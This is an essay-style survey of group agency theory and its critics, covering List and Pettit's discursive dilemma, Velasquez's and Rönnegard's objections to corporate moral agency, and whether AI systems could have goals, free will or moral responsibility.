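# Critiques of group agency theory and of its extension to AI systems

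## What group agency theory claims and how it was extended to AI

Group agency theory is the philosophical view that organised collectives such as companies, courts, churches and states can be agents in their own right, called group agents. On this view, a company can have and act on beliefs and goals that differ from those of the people who own it or work in it. Many defenders add that a corporation can be morally responsible for what it does in a way distinct from its members, a claim known as corporate moral agency. Since the 1990s, a few writers have applied the same reasoning to AI systems. Critics have challenged each of these steps. Much of the dispute concerns the work of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set out the theory in *Group Agency* (2011).

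The rival view is that talk of what a group thinks or wants is a figure of speech. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws only means that all or most industrial workers are. Defenders of group agency can accept this for a social class, which has no way of making decisions, but they deny it for a firm or a court.

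### What makes something an agent

The theory starts from a definition of agency that leaves out any mention of human beings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets three conditions within some environment:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
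- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. So does a much simpler system, the robot that List and Pettit's book uses as its first example of an agent. The robot's sensors scan a surface for bottles or cups lying on their sides, its goal is to have them upright, and it has wheels and grippers to set them right. The definition rests on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of.

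A test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett can help show whether a company meets the conditions. The test is to treat the company as if it had beliefs and desires, and see whether this predicts its behaviour well. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". The stance works well for predicting a dog but poorly for a volcano. For Dennett, anything that passes the test is an intentional agent. List treats predictive success as good evidence of agency, but holds that agency itself consists in meeting the three conditions.

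His main argument that some groups really do meet them runs as follows:

1. Nobody can make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we must ascribe a property to an entity in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

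Premise 1 rests on how social scientists work. Economists model a firm as a rational actor that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit this model better than any human being. Scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a strategic game. Premise 2 is a general principle about what to count as real. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which gives everyone else a reason to believe in both. This reason is provisional because a field's best theories may change, or there may be special reasons to distrust them.

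The argument covers only collectives for which premise 1 holds. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not qualify, since calling them an agent explains nothing. On List's account, workers on strike do not qualify either, because the individual workers are still the ones who act, even though they cooperate and may share an intention. A group can qualify despite internal disagreement. For example, a firm whose members fight over its direction for years still counts as an agent as long as outsiders need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

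Such an account also needs something inside the company that could function as a mind. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French proposed an influential candidate, the corporate internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and the rules that determine which decisions count as the corporation's. French argued that when employees act through this structure, it combines their separate acts and intentions into a corporate decision, made for corporate reasons. He at first concluded that corporations are full moral persons, but later made the weaker claim that they are moral "actors".

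### Three workers and a pay sacrifice

French's structure shows how a company might reach a decision. It does not yet show that the decision could be anything more than a summary of what the people in the company think. For that, the standard argument is an example from Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Three employees own a company together. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to settle the matter by three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would be effective, and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Anyone who answers yes to all three should favour the sacrifice, and anyone who answers no to even one should oppose it. After discussion, they judge like this:

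| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Make the pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each worker's views are consistent. Each doubts one of the three premises, which is enough reason to reject the sacrifice. But they doubt different premises, so a majority accepts each premise while nobody votes for the conclusion that follows from all three.

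The company can decide in two ways. It can poll the workers on the last column, which Pettit calls the conclusion-centred procedure, and the sacrifice fails. Or a chairperson can take a show of hands on each of the three questions and adopt the conclusion that follows from the majority answers. Under this premise-centred procedure, the company decides to make the sacrifice, against the judgement of everyone in it. An earlier version of the example, in Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), had only two premises, and worker C accepted the sacrifice, so the company overruled only a majority.

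Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. It grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who noticed that a panel of judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it votes on the legal issues or on the outcome. No procedure guarantees that a group will follow its members' views on every question and also keep its own views consistent. Requiring unanimity would avoid contradictions but leave the group with no view on many pressing questions. The group could also refuse to draw the consequences of its earlier decisions, but Pettit assumes that no serious group would do this.

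Pettit argues that even if a group never votes on premises and simply votes on each decision as it comes up, its past decisions become premises for later ones, even if nobody plans it. For example, the members of a political party might vote in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on the rest of the budget. One member opposes higher taxes and wants to spend more on defence by cutting other spending. A second also opposes higher taxes, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. The third would raise taxes to spend more on both. Each member's position is consistent, but if the party follows the majority on each vote, it promises to spend more on defence and everything else without raising taxes.

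A party that tolerated such inconsistency would be ridiculed. It could not claim to be pursuing any definite purpose, and it would lose credibility with members and outsiders alike. It can sometimes reverse an earlier decision, but nobody can take a group seriously if it drops its commitments whenever they become awkward. So any group with a lasting purpose comes under heavy pressure to make new judgements that follow from its past ones, even when a majority would now vote the other way. Pettit calls this collectivising reason. He argues that a group which does it shows the consistency over time that we expect of an agent, and that its attitudes are then its own. On his account, when the chairperson announces that the company will give up the pay rise, the company has formed an intention, although no worker yet intends this. The workers will form intentions to carry out the decision, but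 these are effects of the company's intention, so they cannot be what it consists of.

List and Pettit deny that this makes the company a spirit separate from its workers. In their view, a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members, which means that the attitudes cannot differ unless those facts differ. Exact copies of the three workers, with the same judgements and the same readiness to accept the premise-centred procedure, would therefore produce the same company decision.

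The group's view on a question is not a function of the members' views on that question alone. Suppose a second company uses the same procedure, but its three workers answer no to everything. They think the danger is slight, the measure is useless and the loss is unbearable. All three reject the sacrifice, as in the table, but this time the company rejects it too. The workers' votes on the sacrifice are the same in both companies, yet the first company accepts the sacrifice and the second rejects it. A function of those votes alone would have to return both yes and no for the same input, which no function can do. To work out what the company thinks about the sacrifice, you have to know what the workers think about the danger, the measure and the loss.

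List and Pettit argue more generally in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) that a group's judgements must depend on its members' whole sets of judgements ("setwise") and cannot depend on them one proposition at a time ("proposition-wise"). They support this with formal impossibility results about combining individual judgements into collective ones. They infer that group agency involves nothing mysterious, and that a group's view can still differ from its members' views. Critics dispute how much the example proves about agency.

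Pettit acknowledges that such a company does not closely resemble a human being, and he describes group agents as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". The company has no perception or memory of its own, forms judgements only on matters relevant to its purposes, and reasons laboriously.

### From agency to responsibility

A company needs more than intentional agency to be responsible for what it does. The bottle-righting robot and a cat are both intentional agents, but nobody blames either of them. Defenders of corporate moral agency therefore need a further argument, and much of their motive for giving one comes from cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that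 seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which arises when an agent-like entity does harm and no person seems fully responsible for it, though a person who had done the same thing would be. The gap closes if the company itself can bear responsibility.

List is careful about what this shows. A hurricane can also do enormous damage for which no human being is responsible, and no one concludes that the hurricane is to blame. The wish to close a gap is no proof that the entity in question can bear responsibility, so there has to be a separate test of whether it can. He adapts one from the 2011 book. An entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets these conditions:

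- **Moral agency.** It can judge its choices as right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to assess its choices in this way, or reasonable access to that information.
- **Control.** It has the control required to choose between its options.

List treats these conditions as jointly sufficient, perhaps after some fine-tuning. The knowledge condition excuses someone who has been brainwashed or kept in ignorance, and the control condition excuses someone under outside or psychological compulsion. Most of the argument concerns moral agency. List argues that a company can meet this condition if it has procedures for judging its own conduct and acting on the result, and many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees for this purpose.

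Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons in reply. He contrasts a political party with a population. If opinion polls find that a country wants lower taxes and higher spending on defence and everything else, it makes no sense to accuse the country of contradicting itself, since every citizen may hold a consistent view. A party that published the same list would owe voters an explanation, because it has endorsed these positions and can be held to account for them. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that corporations are conversable agents, that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, and that corporations are therefore fit to be held responsible for theirs.

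### The extension to AI

If a company can pass these tests without a human body or brain, perhaps a machine could too. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for AI as early as 1992, and writers on the subject have often taken the corporation as their model. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, applied List and Pettit's conditions directly. She argued that because the law gives rights to companies, which aren't human either, it would be inconsistent to refuse similar rights to an artificial agent that meets the conditions on which companies receive them. Laukyte thought that List and Pettit seemed to reject the parallel, because they had contrasted their very simple robot with the full agency of groups.

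In a 2021 paper, List argues that agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and computer systems, and social in group agents. A company takes in information from many sources, combines it, updates its picture of the world and acts, all through people following procedures. List therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of AI. If so, holding a corporation responsible already means holding an artificial system responsible, and the only open question is which other artificial systems can be held responsible.

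The obvious objection is that any responsibility for what an AI system does must fall on the people who design, own and operate it. List accepts that these people, along with regulators, are often responsible for the parts they play. But he holds that a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent, distinct from all of them. He compares its makers to the parents of an adult, who did much to shape their child but are not normally to blame for what the child does. Even if everyone involved took proper care, the system might still do harm, which would leave the same kind of responsibility gap as the ferry disaster.

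List treats whether a given AI system could fill that gap as an empirical question, with the same test as for a company. He wrote in 2021 that the goal-directed behaviour of existing systems was still far from moral agency. He described two ways to bring it closer: programming in explicit moral constraints, or training a system on many example decisions, as when engineers give a self-driving car thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. A system that succeeded would be conversable, so people could demand justifications from it. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware would rule this out, and he wants regulators to require something like it before autonomous AI is used where the stakes are high.

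List uses similar reasoning to reach his conclusion about rights. A company could not function in the economy without the right to own property, hire staff, make contracts and sue people who break them. These rights are derivative, meaning that society grants them because doing so serves others, whether or not the company matters for its own sake. List thinks some future AI systems may likewise need legal status and a few carefully limited rights to perform their functions, though he ties any stronger moral status to consciousness. A European Parliament report had already recommended in 2017 that the European Commission consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

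## Arguments that corporations are not moral agents

For several decades, most business ethicists who wrote about corporate moral agency defended some form of it. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez was one of the few exceptions, and later critics have built on his work.

### Velasquez on minds, bodies and intentions

In 1983 Velasquez argued that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. The argument depends on a view about where an act comes from:

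1. Moral responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out through bodily movements under their own direct control.
2. A corporation has no mind in which to form an intention, and no body that it controls in the way a person controls an arm.
3. So the people who planned and carried out a corporate act are responsible for it, and the corporation is not.

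One argument against corporate moral agency is that a company cannot act directly, as a person does when they move their own hand. Defenders of corporate moral agency accept that a company has no body and say that it acts through its employees. But an employee has to decide to carry out the company's order, whereas a person can move their hand without anyone else deciding to move it.

Premise 1 is easier to attack. Someone who pays for a murder is responsible for it, even though the killer held the knife. Velasquez could reply that the client also moved to make the offer and hand over the money. This reply saves only a weak form of the premise, and it's hard to see why those movements should matter so much. We blame the client for planning a murder. If the plan is what counts, a company's lack of a body doesn't matter, and its responsibility depends on whether it can have the right sort of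 mind.

Twenty years later, in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) criticized the reasoning that leads people to believe in a separate corporate agent. In outline, the reasoning is that the corporation did something none of its members did, so it must be something other than its members. Velasquez traced this to an elementary mistake derived from the fallacy of division, which is to assume that whatever is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. When four people carry a piano downstairs together, none of them carries it alone, but nobody infers that a fifth party carried it.

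This reply works well against quick arguments for group agents, but less well against Pettit's example of the three workers. The movers all meant to get the piano downstairs, whereas all three workers opposed the pay sacrifice, so it is at least odd to say that they favoured it together. A company can also outlast its entire staff, so it can't simply be the people who work there now.

Velasquez also holds that individual members are causally responsible for every corporate act. He cites 1984 newspaper reports about National Semiconductor, a chip maker that pleaded guilty over a scheme to fake tests. Individual people must have faked those tests, and according to one headline, two workers had tried to stop the cheating. Velasquez worried that focusing on corporate guilt would lead people to neglect justice for individuals.

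List and Pettit can accept that members cause everything a company does, since they think a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members. They deny that this leaves nothing for the company to control. Pettit's analogy is a closed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. A particular molecule triggered the crack, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company's rules and policies can ensure that somebody will do a certain job, whoever that is. On this account, the employee and the company both control the outcome, at different levels.

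The analogy shows how an organisation's structure can explain an event even when its members' actions also explain it. It doesn't show that the organisation is morally responsible, because the boiling also explains an event and nobody blames it. The two workers also apparently objected to what they were doing, which molecules can't do.

Velasquez also argues that corporations do not literally have intentions. In his view, talk of corporate intentions is always as-if intentionality, a notion he takes from the philosopher John Searle. Some of this talk is descriptive, as when an analyst makes a useful prediction by saying that a carmaker "wants" to enter the battery market, much as a gardener might say that a lawn is thirsty. Other attributions are prescriptive, as when a legal rule requires courts to treat a company as intending whatever its board resolved.

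A functionalist will say that the company and the lawn are very different, because a carmaker collects information about battery prices and changes its plans accordingly, while a lawn has nothing that works like a belief about where water is. To treat the two alike, Velasquez has to assume that a state can play the role of an intention without being one, which functionalists deny. The as-if thesis is therefore only as strong as the case against functionalism. Dennett complained that Searle had confused having intentional states with being aware of having them. The philosopher David Rönnegard, who studies corporate responsibility, thinks that awareness is what matters morally.

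### Rönnegard's argument from autonomy

Rönnegard (2013), in *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency*, agrees with Velasquez about intention and action but thinks there is a simpler argument from autonomy. He defines autonomy as control over which of one's desires one acts on. This is less demanding than moral autonomy, which includes the capacity to choose between right and wrong. He uses the weaker notion because, if corporations lack even this, there is no need to ask whether they have moral autonomy.

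His account of autonomy comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A donkey can weigh its desire for hay against its desire for sugar and follow the stronger one. A human being who wants to eat meat can also reflect on that desire, decide that they don't want to be moved by it because they don't want animals killed, and leave the meat alone. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Rönnegard's argument can then be put in five steps:

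1. A moral agent must be able to choose its intentional actions for itself.
2. Choosing for oneself requires second-order desires.
3. Having a desire about another desire requires being aware of that other desire.
4. A corporation's structure and procedures are not aware of anything.
5. So a corporation is not a moral agent.

Rönnegard tests this on Pettit's three workers because he regards Pettit as the only theorist who has really tried to show that an organisation can be autonomous. He concedes that a procedure for keeping a group consistent over time resembles a second-order desire, since it can override what the members want now. But he compares it to a computer running an algorithm with the votes as input. The company isn't aware of choosing anything when the result comes out. The workers also adopted the procedure before it had produced any decisions, so the company can't have chosen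 it. The people who set up the procedure are answerable if it later yields a decision that nobody wants.

Pettit allows that a group may sometimes revise its past commitments instead of following them, and Rönnegard asks who decides when to do so. For the company to decide, it would need a further procedure, whose results could again differ from what the members think. Rönnegard considers such a procedure pointless, because the question only comes up when current members want to reconcile their present wishes with past decisions, and in practice they will settle it themselves. Even after the chairperson announces the pay sacrifice, the workers still have to accept it and carry it out.

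Pettit never denied that members do all of this. Every decision a person makes also depends on neurons, and nobody concludes that the neurons made it. Rönnegard's best answer is that workers, unlike neurons, are moral agents themselves, so someone could always refuse to carry out the result of a corporate procedure. This answer assumes that a decision can't belong to a group agent if it depends on the free choices of the group's members. He treats this assumption as fairly obvious, but it is one of the main claims that defenders of group agency reject.

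Despite the paper's title, the rest of the argument depends on awareness. Without premise 3, a defender could say that a company has attitudes about its own goals whenever its board reviews a growth target and drops it for the sake of safety. Rönnegard would reply that the directors are aware of the target and the company is not. In *Corporations Are Not People Too*, a short piece for the business school INSEAD, he writes that a corporate structure is "oblivious" to its intentions, its actions and its punishments. Whether blame requires this kind of awareness is a larger dispute about consciousness.

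Premise 2 can also be disputed. Rönnegard says he relies on Frankfurt's theory of autonomy because it is so prominent, and that he isn't developing his own. He mentions but doesn't adopt rival accounts on which an agent is autonomous if it responds to a suitable range of reasons. Kendy Hess took this kind of approach in 2014, arguing that corporations have free will because they act from their own reasons and have their own mechanisms for responding to reasons. On that view, the board's review might be enough. Hess (2016) still reviewed Rönnegard's 2015 book, *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency*, fairly favorably, calling it an excellent survey of the theories and a useful addition that raises issues for both sides of the literature to address.

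Rönnegard also offers an argument that would apply even if corporations had intentions. Many defenders of corporate moral agency treat the corporation as a principal and its managers as agents whose acts count as its own. Drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Rönnegard distinguishes agents who follow instructions from "free agents", whom a principal hires to use their own judgement. If you tell someone exactly how to cast your vote, you are morally responsible for the vote. If you hire a free agent, you can accept liability, agreeing to pay for any damage, but the agent remains morally responsible for their own choices.

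Rönnegard argues that moral responsibility for what managers do can't pass to the corporation, because managers have wide discretion. He uses the example of industrial espionage. Someone who hires a spy to steal a rival's secrets is responsible for the theft, even if the spy chooses the method. But managers usually have a much vaguer task, such as increasing profits. If a manager decides to steal secrets to do that, the manager is responsible for the theft. Whoever set the task might be responsible for the pursuit of profit, but not for the crime.

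I think this argument proves less than it seems to. He accepts that a principal may be morally responsible for negligently failing to prevent an agent's act. So a corporation that was a moral agent could still be to blame for setting impossible targets and ignoring the warning signs. That fault would be the corporation's own rather than one transferred from a manager.

### The responsibility gap and the wish to blame

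The best-known argument for corporate responsibility concerns faults of this kind. Pettit, who calls a responsibility gap a "responsibility deficit", illustrates the argument with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized because it left port with its bow doors open. The argument is that someone ought to be fully responsible for such a disaster, and that if no individual is, the company is the only remaining candidate.

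The individuals in a corporation may together bear full responsibility for a harm it causes. In 1989 the philosopher Jan Garrett suggested that juries may be reluctant to convict managers who had no vicious character and intended no harm, even when those managers are together morally responsible for what happened. The lack of convictions would then reflect what courts are willing or able to do, rather than a gap in responsibility.

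Rönnegard rejects the idea that someone must be responsible. He compares a tree that falls by itself and kills a person with a tree that kills a person when several people cut it down. If none of them intended the death or had a duty to prevent it, he sees no moral difference between the two cases. If one of them did have such a duty, that person is to blame. In the ferry case, this means looking for whoever should have made sure that the doors were shut. If a defender says that the company itself was negligent, Rönnegard replies that blaming anything for an omission assumes it had a duty to act, and that only something capable of intending the act can have that duty.

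But the tree example makes the choice look simpler than it is. In an organisation, many people may each slightly neglect a small duty, without anyone's failure being nearly as serious as the disaster that results. Rönnegard can say that there are only these many small faults. This is consistent, but it means accepting that some terrible and avoidable events are nobody's serious wrong, which is the result Pettit wants to avoid.

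Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, argue that prominent writers beg the question by taking the need to hold corporations responsible as a premise and then shaping their theory of agency to fit. They call Pettit's appeal to a responsibility deficit the clearest instance. They also cite the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who worried that without corporate responsibility, corporations would be "let off the moral hook". They point out that the social effects of believing a theory don't make it true. They criticize some opponents of corporate moral agency for the same kind of reasoning, and they don't claim that the view itself is implausible.

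Caulfield and Laufer's objection is fair against anyone who infers that companies are moral agents from our wish to blame them. List concedes this with his hurricane example and offers a separate test of fitness to be held responsible. Pettit's argument also has two steps: that corporations *can* bear moral responsibility, and that they *should*. In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, the legal theorist John Hasnas grants the first for the sake of argument and denies the second. He argues that holding corporations morally responsible achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Pettit uses the responsibility deficit to support the second step, where practical consequences are relevant. So I think the objection succeeds against treating the deficit as evidence of agency, but not against Pettit's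 case as a whole.

The critics' argument about compensation is stronger. If an employee mops a floor carelessly and a customer slips, the employer has to pay, even if it trained and supervised the employee as well as anyone could. Parents may have to pay for a window that their child broke. The duty to pay doesn't depend on the payer having done wrong in either case. The victims of a ferry disaster can therefore have a claim against the company whether or not it is a moral agent.

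Punishment is harder to justify in this way, because it implies that whoever is punished deserves it. Velasquez argued in 1983 that nobody can punish a corporation without also punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent. Rönnegard compares corporate criminal penalties to the collective punishment that the Geneva Conventions forbid. A defender of corporate punishment can reply that sending a parent to prison also hurts the children, but we don't say the court has punished them. This reply works only if the corporation is itself a wrongdoer, since otherwise the harm to its members is not a side effect of punishing a guilty party.

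### Critics of List and Pettit's realism

Other critics dispute List and Pettit's claim that group agents really exist, or that corporations are among them. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) grants that some groups are agents with minds of their own, so that he need not settle the debate over functionalism in the philosophy of mind. He asks which people make up the agent when a large corporation does wrong. He once defended corporate agency in a paper with Laufer but has since changed his mind.

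Strudler's main case is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by management built devices that detected emissions tests and disguised how much the diesel cars polluted. He argues that if the guilty agent consists only of the managers, blaming "Volkswagen" as well adds nothing. If it includes the whole workforce, it includes people who fitted windscreens or served lunch and knew nothing about the fraud. He compares these workers to the enslaved crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. It would be strange to say that everyone on board turned the ship, when only the pirates did.

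Pettit answers that ordinary employees commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespersons say. Strudler thinks employees commit themselves to far less. An electrician at Volkswagen agrees to do wiring when the foreman asks, but hasn't agreed to clean the toilets, let alone join a secret fraud.

This seems right about the electrician, but List and Pettit don't need everyone whose work sustains a group agent to take part in each of its acts. Volkswagen's attitudes could supervene partly on the fact that most employees do their jobs and leave engine design to others. Strudler's alternative also gives individualists only limited support. If a management board can reach a decision that none of its members favours, as he allows for the sake of argument, the responsible party may still be a group agent, though a smaller one.

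The political philosopher Lars Moen (2023) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that List and Pettit overlook how members vote strategically to gain control of what their group decides. Pettit's example of the three workers shows how this could happen. Worker A believes that the danger is serious but opposes the pay sacrifice because A thinks the safety measure wouldn't work. Under the premise-centred procedure, A's honest votes help to bring about the sacrifice. If A instead votes that the danger is *not* serious, a two-to-one majority for that premise becomes a two-to-one majority against it, and the sacrifice fails. B could do the same by voting that the measure is ineffective, and C by voting that there is no serious danger. Any one of them can prevent the outcome that all three oppose, so the group approves the sacrifice only if none of them votes strategically.

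If A does this, the company officially believes that the danger is slight, although two of its three members think it is serious. Anyone who took this belief at face value would misunderstand the company and might wrongly predict its next safety decision. To make sense of it, we have to know what A was trying to achieve. Moen points out that List and Pettit's realism rests on an interpretational account of agency, in which whether something is an agent depends on how well we can make sense of it by treating it as one. So strategic voting threatens the premise that we can't explain certain groups without ascribing agency to them. In an earlier paper, Moen argued that when groups form false beliefs in this way, treating them as agents doesn't help to explain or predict their behaviour.

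Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues against holding corporations morally responsible. Defenders of corporate responsibility say that members can't be fully responsible for decisions that few or none of them support. Moen replies that members are responsible for what the group does because, through their strategic behaviour, they control how it forms its attitudes.

How much this proves depends on the group. Worker A has to know roughly how the others will vote and care more about the pay rise than about giving an honest answer on safety. That's plausible for three people in a room, but less so for judges who must publish their reasons, or for a firm in which thousands of small decisions add up to a policy nobody foresaw. Strategic voting didn't cause the ferry's doors to be left open. Moen's argument is a real problem for using voting examples to show that group agents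 exist, but I don't think it shows that members always have enough control to close a responsibility gap.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by a different argument, that there is no theoretical reason to posit any agent beyond the individual members. Carol Rovane (2014), by contrast, accepts that group agents are real, but thinks List and Pettit can't combine this with their view that human beings are persons by nature in a way that groups are not. For Rovane, the rational unity that makes something a single agent is always a product of effort and will, and it can exist in a whole group, a human life or only part of a human life. If she is right, List and Pettit's moderate position is unstable, but the solution is to take group agents more seriously.

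### Legal accountability as a replacement

Rönnegard thinks much of business ethics has to change if corporations are not moral agents. It would make no literal sense to say that a company ought to care for its staff or pollute less, and these duties would not automatically fall to its managers or anyone else who works there. In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency*, he argues that stakeholder theory, a leading account of what companies owe to the people they affect, depends on the assumption that corporations are moral agents, which its supporters rarely state.

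Rönnegard would replace corporate moral responsibility with legal accountability, which doesn't require the company to be a moral agent. His book describes the corporation as a legal fiction that states created to serve public and private goals, and a state can attach whatever conditions it likes to its own creation. *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* (Rönnegard, 2024) proposes that elected representatives should decide what corporate behaviour is acceptable and that courts should hold companies to it. Business ethicists would then mainly ask what the rules should be, which is a question for political philosophy. For BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, his 2013 paper favoured laws that make the company compensate those affected and laws that deter and punish the individuals actually at fault.

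Rönnegard also hopes to stop companies from acquiring rights they have no moral claim to. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech covers corporate political spending. The majority based this on the rights of people who form associations, not on corporate personhood. Still, Rönnegard fears that anyone who regards corporations as moral agents will have a reason to give them the full set of constitutional rights.

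The proposal is attractive for harms that lawmakers can foresee, but it gives people little basis for criticising a company itself when it does something harmful but legal. They can criticise its managers or campaign for a new law, but a new law may be hard to get if, as Rönnegard himself complains, companies can use their vast resources to influence politics.

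## Whether agency without consciousness is enough for responsibility or moral status

Rönnegard's argument from autonomy relied on the premise that a corporation isn't aware of anything. If awareness is what matters, the argument also applies to an AI system that has no experiences. Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness, and a corporation presumably has none. An entity that lacks it might still have goals, deserve blame or matter for its own sake. These are separate claims, and someone can accept the first and deny the other two.

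### Real goals or a useful way of talking

Velasquez took his notion of as-if intentionality from Searle, whose best-known argument concerns computers. In 1980, Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English and baskets of Chinese characters. He can't read Chinese. People outside pass in questions, he matches the shapes against the rulebook, and he passes out whatever characters it prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a native speaker, but Searle hasn't understood a word. A computer running the same rules would be in his position:

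1. A program manipulates symbols by their shape alone.
2. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to understand what they mean.
3. So running a program is not enough to understand anything.

An AI system could then write fluently about its plans without having any.

Functionalists usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of group agency have a particular reason to side with the functionalists. In Pettit's example, a company decides on a pay sacrifice that all three of its workers oppose. Anyone who accepts this example already denies that a system's attitudes must be present in the people who carry out its procedures. They therefore can't infer that the room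 doesn't understand Chinese just because Searle doesn't, but this gives them no positive reason to think that the room understands anything.

Dennett's intentional stance would give a reason to count the Chinese room as an agent, since people outside can predict its answers by treating it as a Chinese speaker. Many people find this standard too weak, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) compares predictive success to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On List's stronger realism, a system has goals only if something inside it actually functions as a goal.

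Critics often object that nothing inside a language model represents the world. Language models produce text that fits the statistics of their training data, and they may contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes. List answers with research on what the models represent internally. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that language models had learned where places are and when events happened, and that these representations stayed stable across different prompts. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict text could acquire beliefs as a by-product, since representing the world accurately helps with prediction. This is decent evidence that the models do more than parrot text, but it wouldn't persuade Searle, who would count these representations as more symbols.

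Other critics say that ascribing goals to an AI system is only a convenience, because the system is just an algorithm underneath. List points out that a voter prefers one party to another even though the voter's brain is just neurons. The same person can be described at the level of neurons or of preferences, but only the second description usefully explains the vote.

This reply may prove too much, since people also say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer. List would not credit a thermostat or a simple chess computer with choices, because a mechanical description explains their behavior equally well and more simply. The case for real agency is strong only where no such description is practicable, so the evidence depends partly on what human investigators can work out. If engineers explained a language model completely in terms of its circuits, the evidence for its agency would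 weaken even though the model had not changed. A realist can accept this, because a fact can remain after the evidence for it disappears, but should then admit that the chess computer might be an agent too.

Some opponents reject functionalism. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes enactivist theories, which tie agency to the organisation of living things. On these theories, an agent must set its own boundary, have norms that come from the conditions of its survival, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current language models are not agents. But economists don't need such demanding conditions to model a firm as an agent, so a functionalist can treat enactivism as an account of life rather than of agency.

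List argues in a 2025 paper that some AI systems could have free will. He means that such a system is an intentional agent, that it has alternative courses of action, and that its own beliefs and goals make the difference to which one it takes. A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, since each state of the machine fixes the next. List answers that the relevant alternatives are those that a description of the system's beliefs and goals leaves open. This description is much coarser than one of every logic gate. Many arrangements of the gates fit the same beliefs and goals, and they may lead to different actions.

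The third condition, control, depends on what would have happened otherwise. A committee member raises an arm because of an intention to vote yes if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. An AI system controls its actions if they depend on its goals in the same way. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that language models have the control that responsibility requires. A model may represent complex moral judgements, but it also has to be able to take the action it judges better. The doubt is most serious for a chatbot that can only produce text, because any harm depends on what someone else does with the text, and weaker for a system that can send emails or change files.

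None of the three conditions for free will refers to experience, and List holds that an entity could meet them all without being conscious. But he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Great apes probably have free will, yet people do not hold them morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an algorithm lacks this capacity too, because it feels nothing. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves identically, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a *moral* zombie, which gives to charity and betrays its friends just as people do, without ever feeling empathy or remorse. Algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited way, since they already make some decisions that people used to make.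 Her argument that neither can be a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason means caring about something because one understands why it matters.
3. A being that feels nothing can't care about anything, and can't understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

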